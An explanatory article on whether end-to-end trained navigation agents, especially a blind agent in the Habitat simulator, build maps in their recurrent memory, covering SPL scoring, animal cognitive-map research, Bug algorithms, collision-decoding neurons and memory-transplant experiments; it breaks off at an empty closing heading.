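# Maps and memory in navigation agents trained end to end, with and without vision

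## The task, the sensors and what counts as a map

Point-goal navigation is a standard task in robotics and machine learning. An agent, usually a simulated robot, starts somewhere in a building it has never visited and has to reach a point given only its coordinates, such as six metres ahead of the start and three to the left. Robotics engineers traditionally used software that builds a map, works out where the robot is on it and plans a route. Around 2019, neural networks with no mapping software began to solve the task almost perfectly. They had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Several research groups have since looked inside such networks for anything that deserves to be called a map. Psychologists and biologists have argued since the 1940s about what would count as a map in rats,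 chimpanzees and bees, and the same question applies to these networks.

### One episode

The task got its present form from a working group that wanted to make experiments comparable. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the group's recommendations in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. They noted that reaching a point is trivial in an empty space, but that no system at the time could do it in a cluttered building it had not explored.

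*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical version of the task. The agent is a cylinder 0.2 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall that moves through Habitat, a simulator that loads three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Each episode begins at a random spot, which becomes the origin of a new coordinate system, so coordinates from one episode are useless in the next, even in the same building. The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. Turning to face the opposite way takes eighteen actions, and moving down a ten-metre corridor takes forty. In the tests, goals are between 1.2 and 30 metres away, and the walking route is at least 1.1 times the straight-line distance, to exclude episodes that only require walking straight ahead.

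The episode succeeds if the agent chooses "stop" within 0.2 metres of the goal and within 2,000 steps. An agent that passes over the goal and carries on fails. Anderson and colleagues insisted on this rule because an agent can reach a goal by luck. The permitted distance varies between papers, so their success rates are not always comparable. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022), for example, allows 0.36 metres for a wider robot.

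After every action, the position-and-heading sensor, which the papers call "GPS+Compass", gives the agent its location and the direction it faces, relative to the start and without error. No real device does this reliably indoors, and agents that lose the sensor do much worse. With it, the agent can get the straight line to the goal at any moment by simple subtraction, but the sensor doesn't detect obstacles along that line. A sighted agent also receives colour images, range scans or depth images, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface. A blind agent gets only the goal, its position and heading, and its last action.

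During training, the reward depends mainly on progress. Each action is rewarded by how much it shortens the remaining walk to the goal, minus a small penalty per step, and a correct stop adds a bonus. The simulator uses the building's true layout to measure the walking distance around walls, so the floor plan affects the training signal. At test time there is no reward and the buildings are new, so anything specific the agent remembers about a test building must have come through its sensors during that episode.

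### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes that end in a correct stop. It makes no distinction between a direct walk and a long blunder through every room, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second score, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took.

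Three invented episodes show how success rate and SPL differ. In the first, the shortest path is 8 metres and the agent walks 10 before stopping on the goal, so it scores 8/10 = 0.8. In the second, the shortest path is 12 metres and the agent walks 30, including two dead ends, before stopping correctly, so it scores 12/30 = 0.4. In the third, the agent follows a 6-metre route almost exactly but stops half a metre short and scores 0. The success rate is 2/3, or about 67%, while SPL is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

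The denominator uses "max" because an agent may stop just short of the goal and so walk slightly less than the full shortest path. Without it, such an episode would score above 1. The appendix of the 2023 paper by Wijmans and colleagues has "min" instead. This must be a mistake, because with "min" every success would score at least 1 and SPL could never be lower than the success rate, as it is in their results.

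SPL has some known faults. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for the related task of finding objects, points out that turning on the spot does not lower the score, and that a small detour lowers it far more on a short route than on a long one. This makes SPL figures hard to compare between datasets with different typical route lengths. The all-or-nothing success term also makes the average noisy. Researchers still use SPL, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) applies the same formula to robots that follow spoken or written directions.

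### Recurrent memory

A camera image shows only what is in front of the agent at that moment, and a position reading shows even less. If a blind agent is facing its goal from two metres away with a wall in between, its position reading is the same as it would be if the way were clear. The only sign of the wall is that the agent just tried to move forward and its position hardly changed. To use this, the network has to carry information from one step to the next.

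The networks in these experiments do this with a recurrent memory, a vector of numbers that the network rewrites at every step:

h_t = f(o_t, h_(t−1))

At step t, a part of the network called f combines the observation o_t with the previous memory h_(t−1) to produce the new memory h_t. Another part turns h_t into a probability for each of the four actions. The same f applies at every step, so the memory can retain information from two hundred steps ago only if every update since then has preserved it. Usually f is an LSTM ("long short-term memory") or the simpler GRU ("gated recurrent unit"), both of which have learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep. In the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues, the memory consists of 3,072 numbers.

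This recurrent memory is separate from the network's weights, which are the numbers inside f. Training sets the weights over millions or billions of steps, after which they stay fixed. They can hold general facts about buildings, such as that corridors have two sides. The memory starts each episode empty and can hold facts about the building the agent is in.

Nothing in the equation makes h_t a map. The designers did not assign any number in h_t to a patch of floor, and they did not reward the network for representing space. Under this equation, a successful agent's memory might contain little more than the equivalent of "there is a wall on the left, keep following it", or it might contain the layout of every room the agent has visited so far.

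### The puzzle

In early comparisons, classical mapping and planning beat learned networks trained for 5 million steps, but the learned networks won when trained for 75 million. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, spread the training over 64 graphics processors and ran it for 2.5 billion steps, which they put at 80 years of human experience. They used a generic design in which an image-processing network handled the depth images and a two-layer LSTM combined its output with readings from the position-and-heading sensor. One version, trained on scans from the Gibson and Matterport3D collections, succeeded in 99.6% of test episodes in new buildings, with an SPL of 0.941. A year earlier, Anderson and colleagues had written that an SPL of 0.5 would be a good level in reasonably complex unseen environments. In 2022 Partsey and colleagues described this idealised form of the task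 as saturated, citing a network without a mapping part that had reached 100% success on a standard dataset.

Nobody knew how the networks navigated so well. They may build a map in their recurrent memory, in which case "map-free" describes only their design. But a map alone can't easily explain an SPL of 0.94, because an agent that takes nearly the shortest path on its first visit has hardly explored and cannot have mapped rooms it has yet to enter. In 2019 Wijmans and colleagues guessed that their network exploited regularities in how people lay out homes and offices, knowledge that would be stored in its weights. Both explanations could be true, to different degrees in different agents. In 2023 Wijmans and colleagues still described the mechanism as unknown, and looked for it in agents that reach 95% of their goals without vision.

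### Three things called a map

Researchers mean at least three different things by "map", and a good deal of disagreement about these agents comes from sliding between them.

In the weakest sense, which Wijmans and colleagues adopt in 2023, a map is a stored representation of space that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. Someone who has walked round three sides of a courtyard and then cuts straight across has a map in this sense, whatever form it takes in the head. From here on, "map" without an adjective has this meaning. Partsey and colleagues distinguish an explicit map, which an engineer designs into the system, from the implicit spatial understanding that may emerge from training.

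An occupancy map is a top-down grid in which each cell records whether a robot can move there. A robot can use this map to plan shortcuts, but it could also take shortcuts without one, for instance by storing which doorways connect to which and relying on its camera for the details.

The cognitive map is the oldest and most demanding of the three. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats in mazes learn something like a map of their surroundings, while colleagues thought they learned chains of responses to stimuli. In an experiment from his laboratory, rats learned a roundabout path to food. When that path was blocked and new ones fanned out in different directions, more rats chose a path pointing almost at the food than chose any other. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book of the previous year, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, called Tolman's use of the idea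 "rather loose and ill-defined" and defined it more precisely. Their map is a set of places joined by the distances and directions between them, and an animal can use it to reach places, even those out of sight, by any available route. They contrasted it with route strategies such as "go to the light" or "turn right at the corner". They also linked the map to neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

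As Wijmans and colleagues read this standard, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is starting. No agent with a position-and-heading sensor can meet the standard in full, because the sensor gives it that information. They accept in an appendix that their results do not cover the definition, though they write of "cognitive maps" elsewhere in the paper. A looser standard raises a similar problem. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a review of animal navigation, most investigators require at least that an animal hold many locations in one coordinate system and be able to work out a path between any two of them. The sensor already provides the coordinate system, which leaves the agent to fill it in.

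### Chimpanzees, ants and bees

Emil Menzel's 1973 experiment with chimpanzees is the animal study closest to the later work on networks. According to a grant summary on Grantome, an experimenter hid up to 18 piles of food in a one-acre field while carrying along one chimpanzee from a group of six, which could watch. When released several minutes later, the chimpanzee found most of the food, taking a route close to the shortest possible instead of retracing the experimenter's walk. A memory of the walk as a sequence of turns would not explain how it visited the piles in a different order. Wijmans and colleagues built a version of this experiment in which one network's memory took the place of the carried walk.

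However, a shortcut is weaker evidence of a cognitive map than it looks. *Navigating space and the developing mind* argues that Tolman's result, which became a textbook standard, did not strictly prove that the rats had a cognitive map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* warns that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, and reports that by 1996 some researchers wanted to drop the concept.

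The dispute is sharpest over insects, because many of them can navigate without landmarks. They use path integration, keeping a running total of their own movements that gives them the direction and distance home. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) offered an alternative account of how ants and bees navigate. They built an artificial neural network that combines path integration with a bank of separate landmark memories and has no overall map to join them. When another group reported evidence for a map in honeybees in 2014, Cheung and colleagues replied with a letter whose title began "Still no convincing evidence". In later field experiments, described in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants walked in channels that hid any familiar landmark and still took new, direct routes between two known feeding places. Path integration was enough for this, because an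 ant that has stored a vector from the nest to each site can subtract one from the other to get the route between them.

Researchers who think bees have a map also have field data. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which bees were caught at a feeder, moved in a dark box and tracked by radar. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder. After searching, they flew straight for many metres to the hive or back to the feeder, neither of which they could see from where the straight flight began. Randolf Menzel (no connection with the chimpanzee work) argues in a 2023 review, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, that bees hold a network of places linked by their pictures of the landscape. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that bumblebees store several vectors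 at once in long-term memory. They think these memories could be the basis of a map, but they call the existence of cognitive maps in insects "highly contentious".

A blind agent's sensor does perfect path integration for it, so the agent, like an ant, can walk straight across open floor to a known point without a map. Such a walk is therefore no evidence that it has one. The interesting cases are those in which the agent goes around an obstacle it is not currently sensing, or heads through a gap in one.

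### Behaviour, decoding and ablation

Behavioural evidence for a map comes from watching where an agent goes, ideally in a situation where a map and other mechanisms would lead to different routes. Its strength is that it shows the agent using what is in its memory. But quite different mechanisms can produce the same route, as the ants show. Experimenters on networks have an advantage over biologists here, because they choose the agent's senses. Wijmans and colleagues made their agents blind partly to rule out landmarks, smells and the position of the stars, all of which biologists have proposed as explanations for how animals navigate.

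Decoding examines the agent's memory directly. The experimenter freezes the trained agent, runs it through many episodes and records the memory vector along with some fact about the world, such as which floor cells around the path are free. A separate model, the decoder, is then trained to predict the fact from the vector. Its accuracy in buildings that neither network was trained on shows how much information about the fact can be read from the memory. Some of that accuracy would remain even if the agent had not learned to store the fact. Position readings enter the memory at every step, and even a network with random weights retains some information about them. The decoder also learns how buildings are typically laid out, and may predict a second wall wherever it detects a first.

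The experimenter therefore needs a control. Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained network along the trained agent's path and gave its memory to a decoder of the same kind. Both decoders can learn about architecture, and both memories received readings from the same route, so a gap in decoding accuracy is a reasonable measure of what training added. The result of this comparison can depend on the accuracy metric. Decoding cannot show that the agent uses the decoded information, because a memory might contain a readable floor plan that has no effect on any action. A poor score also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the memory may store it in a form that this decoder cannot read.

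Ablation tests whether an agent uses a part of its network or its memory. The experimenter removes or overwrites part of the network, or erases the memory, and sees what the agent can no longer do. If the agent's success rate collapses, it depended on what was removed. But erasing the whole memory destroys any floor plan along with any note about the nearest wall, so the collapse does not show which one mattered. The agent may also fail only because the ablation has put it in a state it never met in training. Wijmans and colleagues raise this problem about their own test, in which they cut an agent's memory down to its most recent steps. They avoided it by training new agents under the same limit from the beginning. This takes a lot of computing, and it measures how much memory the task requires rather than how much the original agent was using. If a decoder has located the part of the memory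 that carries a particular fact, the experimenter can run a more specific test by overwriting that part alone and seeing whether the agent takes a different route.

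## An agent without vision that reaches 95% of its goals

A navigation agent with a camera can often see where to go next, so its success is poor evidence about its memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent without a camera. It can detect a wall only by walking into it, yet it reaches 95% of its goals. Georgia Tech (2023), the first author's university, quotes Wijmans as surprised that agents can navigate unfamiliar places without vision. It also reports that the paper was one of four to win an outstanding-paper award at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

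### Inputs and network

Besides the goal, its position and heading and its last action, the network receives a near-goal signal at each step. This is the distance to the goal with a ceiling of half a metre:

min(‖g − p‖, 0.5)

Here g is the goal and p is the agent's position. The signal stays at 0.5 until the agent comes within half a metre of the goal, then falls as the agent gets closer. Wijmans and colleagues added it because the agent did not learn to stop reliably without it. Stopping takes some precision, because "stop" counts only within 0.2 metres of the goal and a single step covers 0.25 metres. The signal adds no new information, since the network could in principle compute it from the goal and the position.

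Each of the four numerical inputs passes through its own small layer, which turns it into 32 numbers, and the last action becomes another 32. These 160 numbers go into an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each LSTM unit carries two values from step to step, an output and an internal "cell" value, so the recurrent memory holds 3 × 512 × 2 = 3,072 numbers. A final layer converts the LSTM's output into probabilities for the four actions and an estimate of future reward. Only the training algorithm uses the reward estimate.

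### Training

The agent trained in 483 scanned buildings, 411 from the Gibson collection and 72 from Matterport3D. Sixteen graphics processors each ran 16 copies of the agent, each copy in a different building. After every 256 steps per copy, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the agent more likely to repeat actions that had turned out better than expected. Training stopped when performance levelled off, after about 2 billion steps in total, or roughly 30,000 of these rounds.

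The reward at step t was:

r_t = 2.5 × Success, if the action is "stop"

r_t = −Δd_t − 0.001, for any other action

Success is 1 for a correct stop and 0 otherwise, and Δd_t is the change in the remaining walking distance. A full step along the shortest route therefore gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.001 = 0.249, and a turn on the spot gives −0.001. Because d is walking distance, the agent also earns reward for walking away from the goal when the only door lies in that direction.

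The reward formula puts little pressure on the agent to hurry. Over a whole episode, the progress terms add up to the initial distance minus the final distance, whatever route the agent takes, because the intermediate distances cancel. A successful episode with a 10-metre route earns about 12.5 minus 0.001 per step, so 500 wasted steps reduce the total by only half a point. Most of the pressure comes from the training algorithm's discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to about 37%. The agent therefore has reason to prefer short routes, but some detours are worthwhile if they make success more certain.

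### Scores

Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent on 1,008 episodes, 56 in each of 18 Matterport3D buildings that were not in the training set. It reached the goal in 95.1% (±1.3) of the episodes, including some in which it had to travel more than 25 metres and take hundreds of actions. Its SPL was 62.9 (±1.6) on a scale from 0 to 100.

They compared it with an agent from *Habitat Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* that had a depth camera and scored 94.0% success and an SPL of 83.0. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained that agent on their own, larger collection of scanned buildings. The difference in success rate is within the blind agent's margin of error, so the two are about equally likely to reach the goal. The comparison is loose because the agents trained in different buildings. The 2019 DD-PPO agent, which also had a depth camera, did better, with 99.6% success, though on different test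 episodes.

The two agents differ much more in how far they walk. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, which is 66% for the blind agent and 88% for the sighted one. The blind agent's successful walks are therefore about one and a half times as long as they need to be. That is still remarkably short for an agent that has to find walls by bumping into them.

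### The Bug algorithm

To judge whether 62.9 is a good score, one needs to know what a sensible fixed procedure could achieve with the same senses. Robotics has had such procedures since Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little a robot needs to know in order to reach a target. Their robot is a point on a plane. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, it feels contact with an obstacle, and it can store only a few numbers. People now call the resulting methods Bug algorithms, and they share one loop:

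1. Walk in a straight line towards the goal.
2. On touching an obstacle, note the place (the "hit point") and turn left or right.
3. Follow the edge of the obstacle.
4. At some "leave point", let go of the edge and return to step 1.

Shehu's lecture slides, *Bug Algorithms with Tactile (Contact) Sensors*, point out that the versions differ in how they choose the leave point. Bug1, the most cautious, goes all the way around each obstacle, records the point on its edge closest to the goal, and returns there before leaving. It may have to travel one and a half times the obstacle's perimeter.

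Step 2 is the weak point because the robot can't determine at the hit point which way around is shorter. Lumelsky and Stepanov therefore fix the direction in advance, for example always left. Wijmans and colleagues instead gave their "clairvoyant" Bug an oracle that supplies the better direction at each wall, based on the building's layout. This Bug reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46.0. Because it never failed, its average efficiency was also 46%, compared with 66% for the blind agent.

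The oracle helps so little because it only determines whether the Bug turns left or right, and only once the Bug has hit a wall. Suppose the agent stands in the middle of a room six metres square, the goal lies beyond the front wall, and the only door is in the middle of the back wall, three metres behind the agent. The Bug walks three metres forward to the front wall, three along it to the corner, six down the side wall and three along the back wall, a total of 15 metres to reach the door. The oracle makes no difference here because the left and right routes are equally long. The Bug cannot do better because it never turns before it touches something, and after that it follows the outline of every alcove and cupboard on the way.

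The Bug's SPL of 0.46 may come from an earlier paper. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reported the same score for a wall-following oracle of the same kind, on validation episodes from Gibson. On routes longer than 10 metres, that oracle's SPL fell to 0.05, which implies enormous detours, failures or both. The match may be a coincidence, but four people worked on both papers, and the later one gives no margin of error for the Bug's SPL. If it reused the earlier figure, it compared the Bug and the blind agent in different buildings. The blind agent is probably still more efficient, because the gap is 17 points, but the exact size of that gap should be treated with some caution.

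A theorem in the 1987 paper also bears on the blind agent. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that for any method limited to these senses, some arrangement of obstacles makes the path at least about as long as the straight-line distance plus the perimeters of all the obstacles near the target. In the proof, they start the robot at the closed end of an imaginary corridor that opens away from the target, let the method run, and then keep only the stretches of wall that the robot touched. A robot that senses by contact would have taken the same path without the other walls, so the walls that remain are exactly those that lengthened its path.

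The argument covers both deterministic and random methods, so it also applies to a trained network. The blind agent senses no more than the 1987 robot, so it cannot be efficient in every possible building. It can be efficient on average because real homes are far from the worst case, and over 2 billion steps of training it could learn how they differ from it. Wijmans and colleagues did not measure how much of the 17-point lead comes from this general knowledge of homes and how much from what the agent remembers about the building it is in.

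### Wall-following

The blind agent outperforms the Bug but behaves rather like one, spending most of a typical episode close to a wall. Wijmans and colleagues found this surprising, because the agent is rewarded for arriving quickly and walls are seldom on the straightest route. They suggested that it stays near walls because it can locate obstacles only by contact and because the building is unknown to it, even in training. The agent trains in the same 483 buildings repeatedly, but the coordinates are new each time and it cannot see, so it has no immediate way to recognise where it is.

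Following a wall makes sense under those conditions. An agent that crosses the middle of a room learns only that the floor along its path is clear, but one that follows the wall will eventually reach an exit, because every exit is a gap in a wall.

Wijmans and colleagues tested the second reason by training the same network separately in each of three buildings, using fixed global coordinates so that a given pair of numbers always meant the same spot on the floor. These agents were also blind, but they learned the shortest paths instead of following walls. They reached an average SPL of 99 in their own building, but their success rate in a new building was 0%.

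This control shows that blindness alone does not make a network of this design follow walls. When the building never changes and the coordinates are fixed, the best action depends only on the agent's position, its heading and the goal. Training can store the best action for every spot in the weights, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything about the current episode. Those stored actions are wrong in a different building. The agent trained in 483 buildings couldn't rely on them, so it had to learn how to find out about its surroundings during an episode, which is why it still works in new buildings.

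The control changes two things at once, the number of buildings and the coordinate system. Wijmans and colleagues do not report an agent trained in one building with a fresh coordinate system each time, which would be an interesting intermediate case. Such an agent could memorize the floor plan, but would have to work out from its first few collisions where in the plan it had started.

The researchers offer less direct support for the first reason, that the agent feels its way by bumping into things. A direct test would be to give the agent vision, keep the buildings unfamiliar and measure how much time it still spends near walls. Instead, they checked a precondition, whether the agent registers collisions at all.

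### How an agent without touch can notice a wall

Unlike the 1987 robot, the blind agent has no contact sensor, but it can infer contact by comparing its current position with the one it remembers from the previous step. A forward move should take it 0.25 metres in the direction it faces. If it is facing along the x-axis at x = 3.00 and moves forward, the next reading should be 3.25. If the reading is still 3.00, something was in the way.

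How a collision appears in the readings depends on a simulator setting. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes the two options in Habitat. With "sliding", an agent that pushes against a wall at an angle moves along it. With "blocking", the simulator rejects the step and the agent stays more or less where it was. In both cases, Habitat records a collision when the agent moves less than the commanded distance.

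With blocking, collisions are easy to detect because the agent has either moved or not. With sliding, an agent pushing against a wall at 30 degrees still travels 0.25 × cos 30°, or about 0.22 metres. That is only 3 centimetres short of a full step, so a test that only checks whether the agent moved would miss the collision. Pham and colleagues tried such a test on six agents that follow written directions, and with sliding on, it missed 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained a collision. But a slide gives more information than a dead stop, because the agent moves parallel to the wall and so its direction of movement shows which way the wall runs.

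Wijmans and colleagues do not state which setting they used, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sliding is the simulator's default. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced the simulator, describes agents sliding along walls and gives them the same cylindrical body as the blind agent, 0.2 by 1.5 metres. The test episodes also come from that paper. According to *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), sliding was consistent with earlier work on the task, and a 2020 competition both replaced sliding with blocking and widened turns from 10 degrees to 30. The blind agent turns by 10 degrees, as in the older set-up.

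However, Kadian and colleagues, whose team included four of the blind agent's researchers, had described sliding as a way for agents to cheat and had changed Habitat so that researchers could switch it off. Many then did. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the published code of six navigation systems and found sliding switched off in five. Sliding was probably on for the blind agent, given its body, turning angle and test episodes, but these details do not prove it.

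The setting could affect scores considerably. When Pham and colleagues switched from sliding to blocking without retraining their six agents, success fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, mostly because agents got stuck. Kadian and colleagues tested a depth-camera agent trained with sliding in Gibson buildings, and its SPL dropped from 0.66 to 0.35 when they turned sliding off. Training without sliding reduces the loss but does not always eliminate it. Monaci and colleagues trained and tested agents under each setting on a related task, in which a photograph shows the goal. One design succeeded in 83% of episodes with sliding and 45% without. A stronger design, whose vision system had first learned to compare pairs of images, succeeded in 91% with sliding and 82% without.

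All of those agents could see, so they could avoid at least some walls. An agent that finds its way by touching walls would presumably depend on the setting even more. If the blind agent could slide, part of its wall-following may be very simple, because it can keep choosing "forward" at a slant and let the simulator carry it along the wall. With blocking, it would have to turn by 10 degrees, try again and perhaps turn once more, which is harder. The extra turns would use up some of its 2,000 steps but hardly affect its SPL, since turning on the spot adds no distance. Training the blind agent under both settings would show how much the 95% depends on sliding, an aid that no physical robot has.

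### Ten numbers that register collisions

Whichever setting was used, the agent's memory contains a record of collisions. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple decoder to predict from the memory whether the agent's last action had led to a collision. The decoder multiplies each of the memory's 3,072 numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts a collision if the sum is high enough. They trained it on a million samples and tested it on 20,000 samples from buildings outside the training set, and it was correct on 98% of them.

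They compare this with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. That baseline is low because turns never cause collisions. If, say, four actions in five are collision-free, a decoder that always answered "no collision" would score 80%. They also report no untrained-network control for this decoder, so some of its accuracy may not come from the agent's training. Still, a simple weighted sum can't easily compare two positions with a heading and a command by itself, so the network has probably done most of that comparison before the decoder reads the result.

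Wijmans and colleagues then looked for where in the memory this information is. They retrained the decoder with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. When they kept just the ten memory values with the largest weights and discarded the other 3,062, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. They call these ten values collision-detection neurons. The term is slightly loose, because each LSTM unit contributes two values to the memory and the ten may include both values of the same unit.

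They also plotted the ten values in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar data points close together. The points formed four separate clusters. One contained forward moves that ended in a collision, another contained forward moves that didn't, and the other two contained turns. The last action is one of the network's inputs, so a division into forward moves, left turns and right turns could come almost directly from that input. But no input distinguishes a forward move that hit a wall from one that didn't, so the network has to compute that difference.

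A record of collisions would be useful to an agent. Under blocking, Pham and colleagues found that when a forward step failed at a given position and heading, it almost always failed there again, yet their agents kept trying. When they added a simple rule that recorded these failures and turned the agent away, one agent's success rate rose from 50.5% to 57.6%.

But decoding alone does not prove that these ten values make the agent turn at a wall. The agent could be acting on another copy of the same information elsewhere in its memory. The discarded values may well contain such a copy, because the penalty discourages the decoder from using duplicates.

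Overwriting the ten units could test whether the agent uses them to respond to collisions. One could set them to their usual collision pattern while the agent crosses open floor and see whether it turns as if it had hit something, or hold them at their "moved freely" pattern while it pushes against a wall and see whether it keeps pushing. Wijmans and colleagues report neither experiment. Their evidence that the agent's memory can guide behaviour comes from giving the whole memory to a second agent.

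## What a second agent can do with the first agent's memory

The collision decoder shows that the blind agent's memory covers its last action. An agent that remembered only its last action could follow walls but could not learn its way around a building. Wijmans and colleagues therefore measured how much of its past the blind agent depends on. They then gave its final memory to a second agent to see whether that agent would find a shorter route.

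### How far back the memory reaches

To measure this, they limited the trained agent's memory to its last k observations. At each step t they set the memory to zero, fed in those k observations in order, and let the agent choose its action from the result:

h_(t−k) = 0

h_i = f(o_i, h_(i−1)), for i = t−k+1, ..., t

At the next step they discarded this memory and built a new one from the k most recent observations at that point.

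With k = 1, the agent has only its current readings. It has no previous position to compare them with, so it cannot detect collisions, and it reaches almost none of its goals. Performance improves as k grows and levels off only at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. The agent travels 89 metres on average in 1,000 steps. It would travel 250 metres if every step were a full step forward, so nearly two-thirds of its actions must be turns or pushes against walls.

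Performance may stop rising at 1,000 steps mostly because of how long the difficult episodes last, since a limit of k steps changes nothing in an episode shorter than k. The agent covers about 9 centimetres per step, so even a 30-metre route, the longest in the tests, would take it only about 500 steps at its average efficiency of 66%. An episode of more than 1,000 steps must be one in which it went badly astray. Performance was therefore bound to level off once k exceeded the length of nearly every episode. The rise up to that point is still evidence that the agent uses old information.

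The limit also puts the agent in states it never met in training, such as having an empty memory twelve metres from its start. Wijmans and colleagues trained new agents under a fixed limit, and these did better than the original agent under the same limit, so the unfamiliar states probably hurt the original agent's performance. Performance again rose with k, but at k = 256 it was still below that of the agent with unlimited memory. At 9 centimetres per step, 256 steps amount to about 23 metres of walking. They could not train agents with a larger k because of the computing required. An agent with k = 128 takes 128 times as much computing to train, since the network has to process 128 observations for every action.

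The shortfall at 256 may not be entirely due to memory. Performance did not rise steadily with k, and Wijmans and colleagues suspect a side effect of their method. A limit of k in effect multiplies the data used for each weight update by k, and networks trained on very large batches often do worse on new cases. Still, both experiments suggest that the agent benefits from information hundreds of steps old.

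Neither experiment shows what that information is. It could be as little as the fact that a corridor the agent tried 300 steps ago was a dead end.

### The transplant

The next experiment is modelled on Menzel's work with chimpanzees that watched food being hidden. It has four steps:

1. The first agent walks from its start, S, to its goal, T. If it fails, the experimenters drop the episode.
2. They copy the 3,072 numbers in its memory at the moment it stops.
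3. They start a second agent with those numbers in its memory instead of zeros.
4. The second agent has to walk from S to T again or, in another version, from T back to S. It uses the first agent's coordinate system.

The second agent is also blind and has the same network design, but it has its own weights. It learns them in the training buildings by the same reinforcement learning, starting each episode with a memory that the first agent left behind. The first agent's training doesn't use the second agent's results, so the first agent isn't rewarded for leaving a useful memory. Both agents are new to the test buildings, so any information the second agent has about a test building at the start must come from the first agent's walk. Other researchers have turned this memory transplant into a training method.

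The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0 (±1.6) walking from S to T, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. It did equally well from T to S, within the margin of error. It also took more direct routes than the first agent and rarely followed walls.

Wijmans and colleagues ran two controls, each with its own second agent. One started with an empty memory, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the first agent's path. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one. The second agent that started with the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success rate than both controls, which puts the controls at an SPL of about 72.

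### How much of the gain comes from the memory

Only 13 points of the 22-point rise from 62.9 to 85.0 can be credited to the memory, because a second agent with an empty memory already scores about 9 points more than the first agent. That 9-point gain is odd, given that Wijmans and colleagues argue that without useful information in the memory, the second agent should do about as well as the first, since it trains on essentially the same task.

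About 3 points of the 9-point difference arise because the second agent skips the episodes in which the first agent failed. The first agent's SPL of 62.9 includes a zero for each of those episodes, which are 5% of the total. On the episodes that both agents attempt, the first agent's SPL is 62.9/0.951, or 66.1, which leaves a difference of about 6 points.

The second agent's starting direction may account for some of the rest. Even when it starts at S, it faces the way the first agent was facing on arrival at T. This heading is a small clue about the route, although Wijmans and colleagues describe the empty-memory agent as having no information at the start. If the first agent arrived facing west, it probably approached the goal from the east, and a second agent could learn to try the eastern side of an obstacle first. The clue is much stronger on the way back from T to S, because turning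 around and walking forward is usually a good start. Starting the second agent in a random direction would show how much the heading helps, but Wijmans and colleagues do not report such a test.

Training could also have contributed. The second agents practised only on episodes that the first agent had completed, and they started from many different headings, which may have taught them a slightly better general strategy. The published results do not show where the 6 points come from.

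The 13-point gain over the control agents is the fairer measure, since the controls had the same selection of episodes, starting headings and training procedure. The effect is still large, because the controls fall about 28 points short of a perfect score and the first agent's memory removes nearly half of that shortfall.

The untrained network is a less demanding control than it seems. With typical random weights, an LSTM's gates keep only about half of the old memory at each step, so after 20 steps about a millionth of a reading remains. Such a memory holds almost nothing from the early part of the walk, so it predictably helped no more than zeros. The comparison shows that the first agent had to learn to retain its experience, but not that it retained more than the path it walked. Giving a second agent a plain list of the first agent's positions would have been a good test of that, but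 the paper has no such control.

The transplant also does not show whether the first agent uses the information that the second agent finds. The second agent is in effect a decoder trained to read this kind of memory, and it produces a walk instead of a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues did not send the first agent back to S to test whether it could use its own memory to take a shorter route.

Another task gives some reason for doubt. In *GOAT-Bench* (2024), agents look for one target after another in the same house, so what they see on the way to one could help them find the next. The researchers tested this by erasing the memory after each target. Erasing it had little effect on a sighted network trained end to end, whose SPL fell from 9.4 to 9.0 and success rate from 16.8% to 14.9%. The SPL of a modular system with a purpose-built memory fell from 17.6 to 9.4. The network was poor at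 the task to begin with and may have stored little useful information, so this is weak evidence about the blind agent. It does show that a recurrent memory can last through an episode without being much use for the next goal.

Memories designed for reuse seem to carry over. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) describes a navigation system that can keep its structured spatial memory between sessions. In the examples its developers plotted, the system took shorter routes in the second session when it inherited the memory from the first. The blind agent's case is more surprising because nobody designed its memory to be passed on.

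### The comparison with vision

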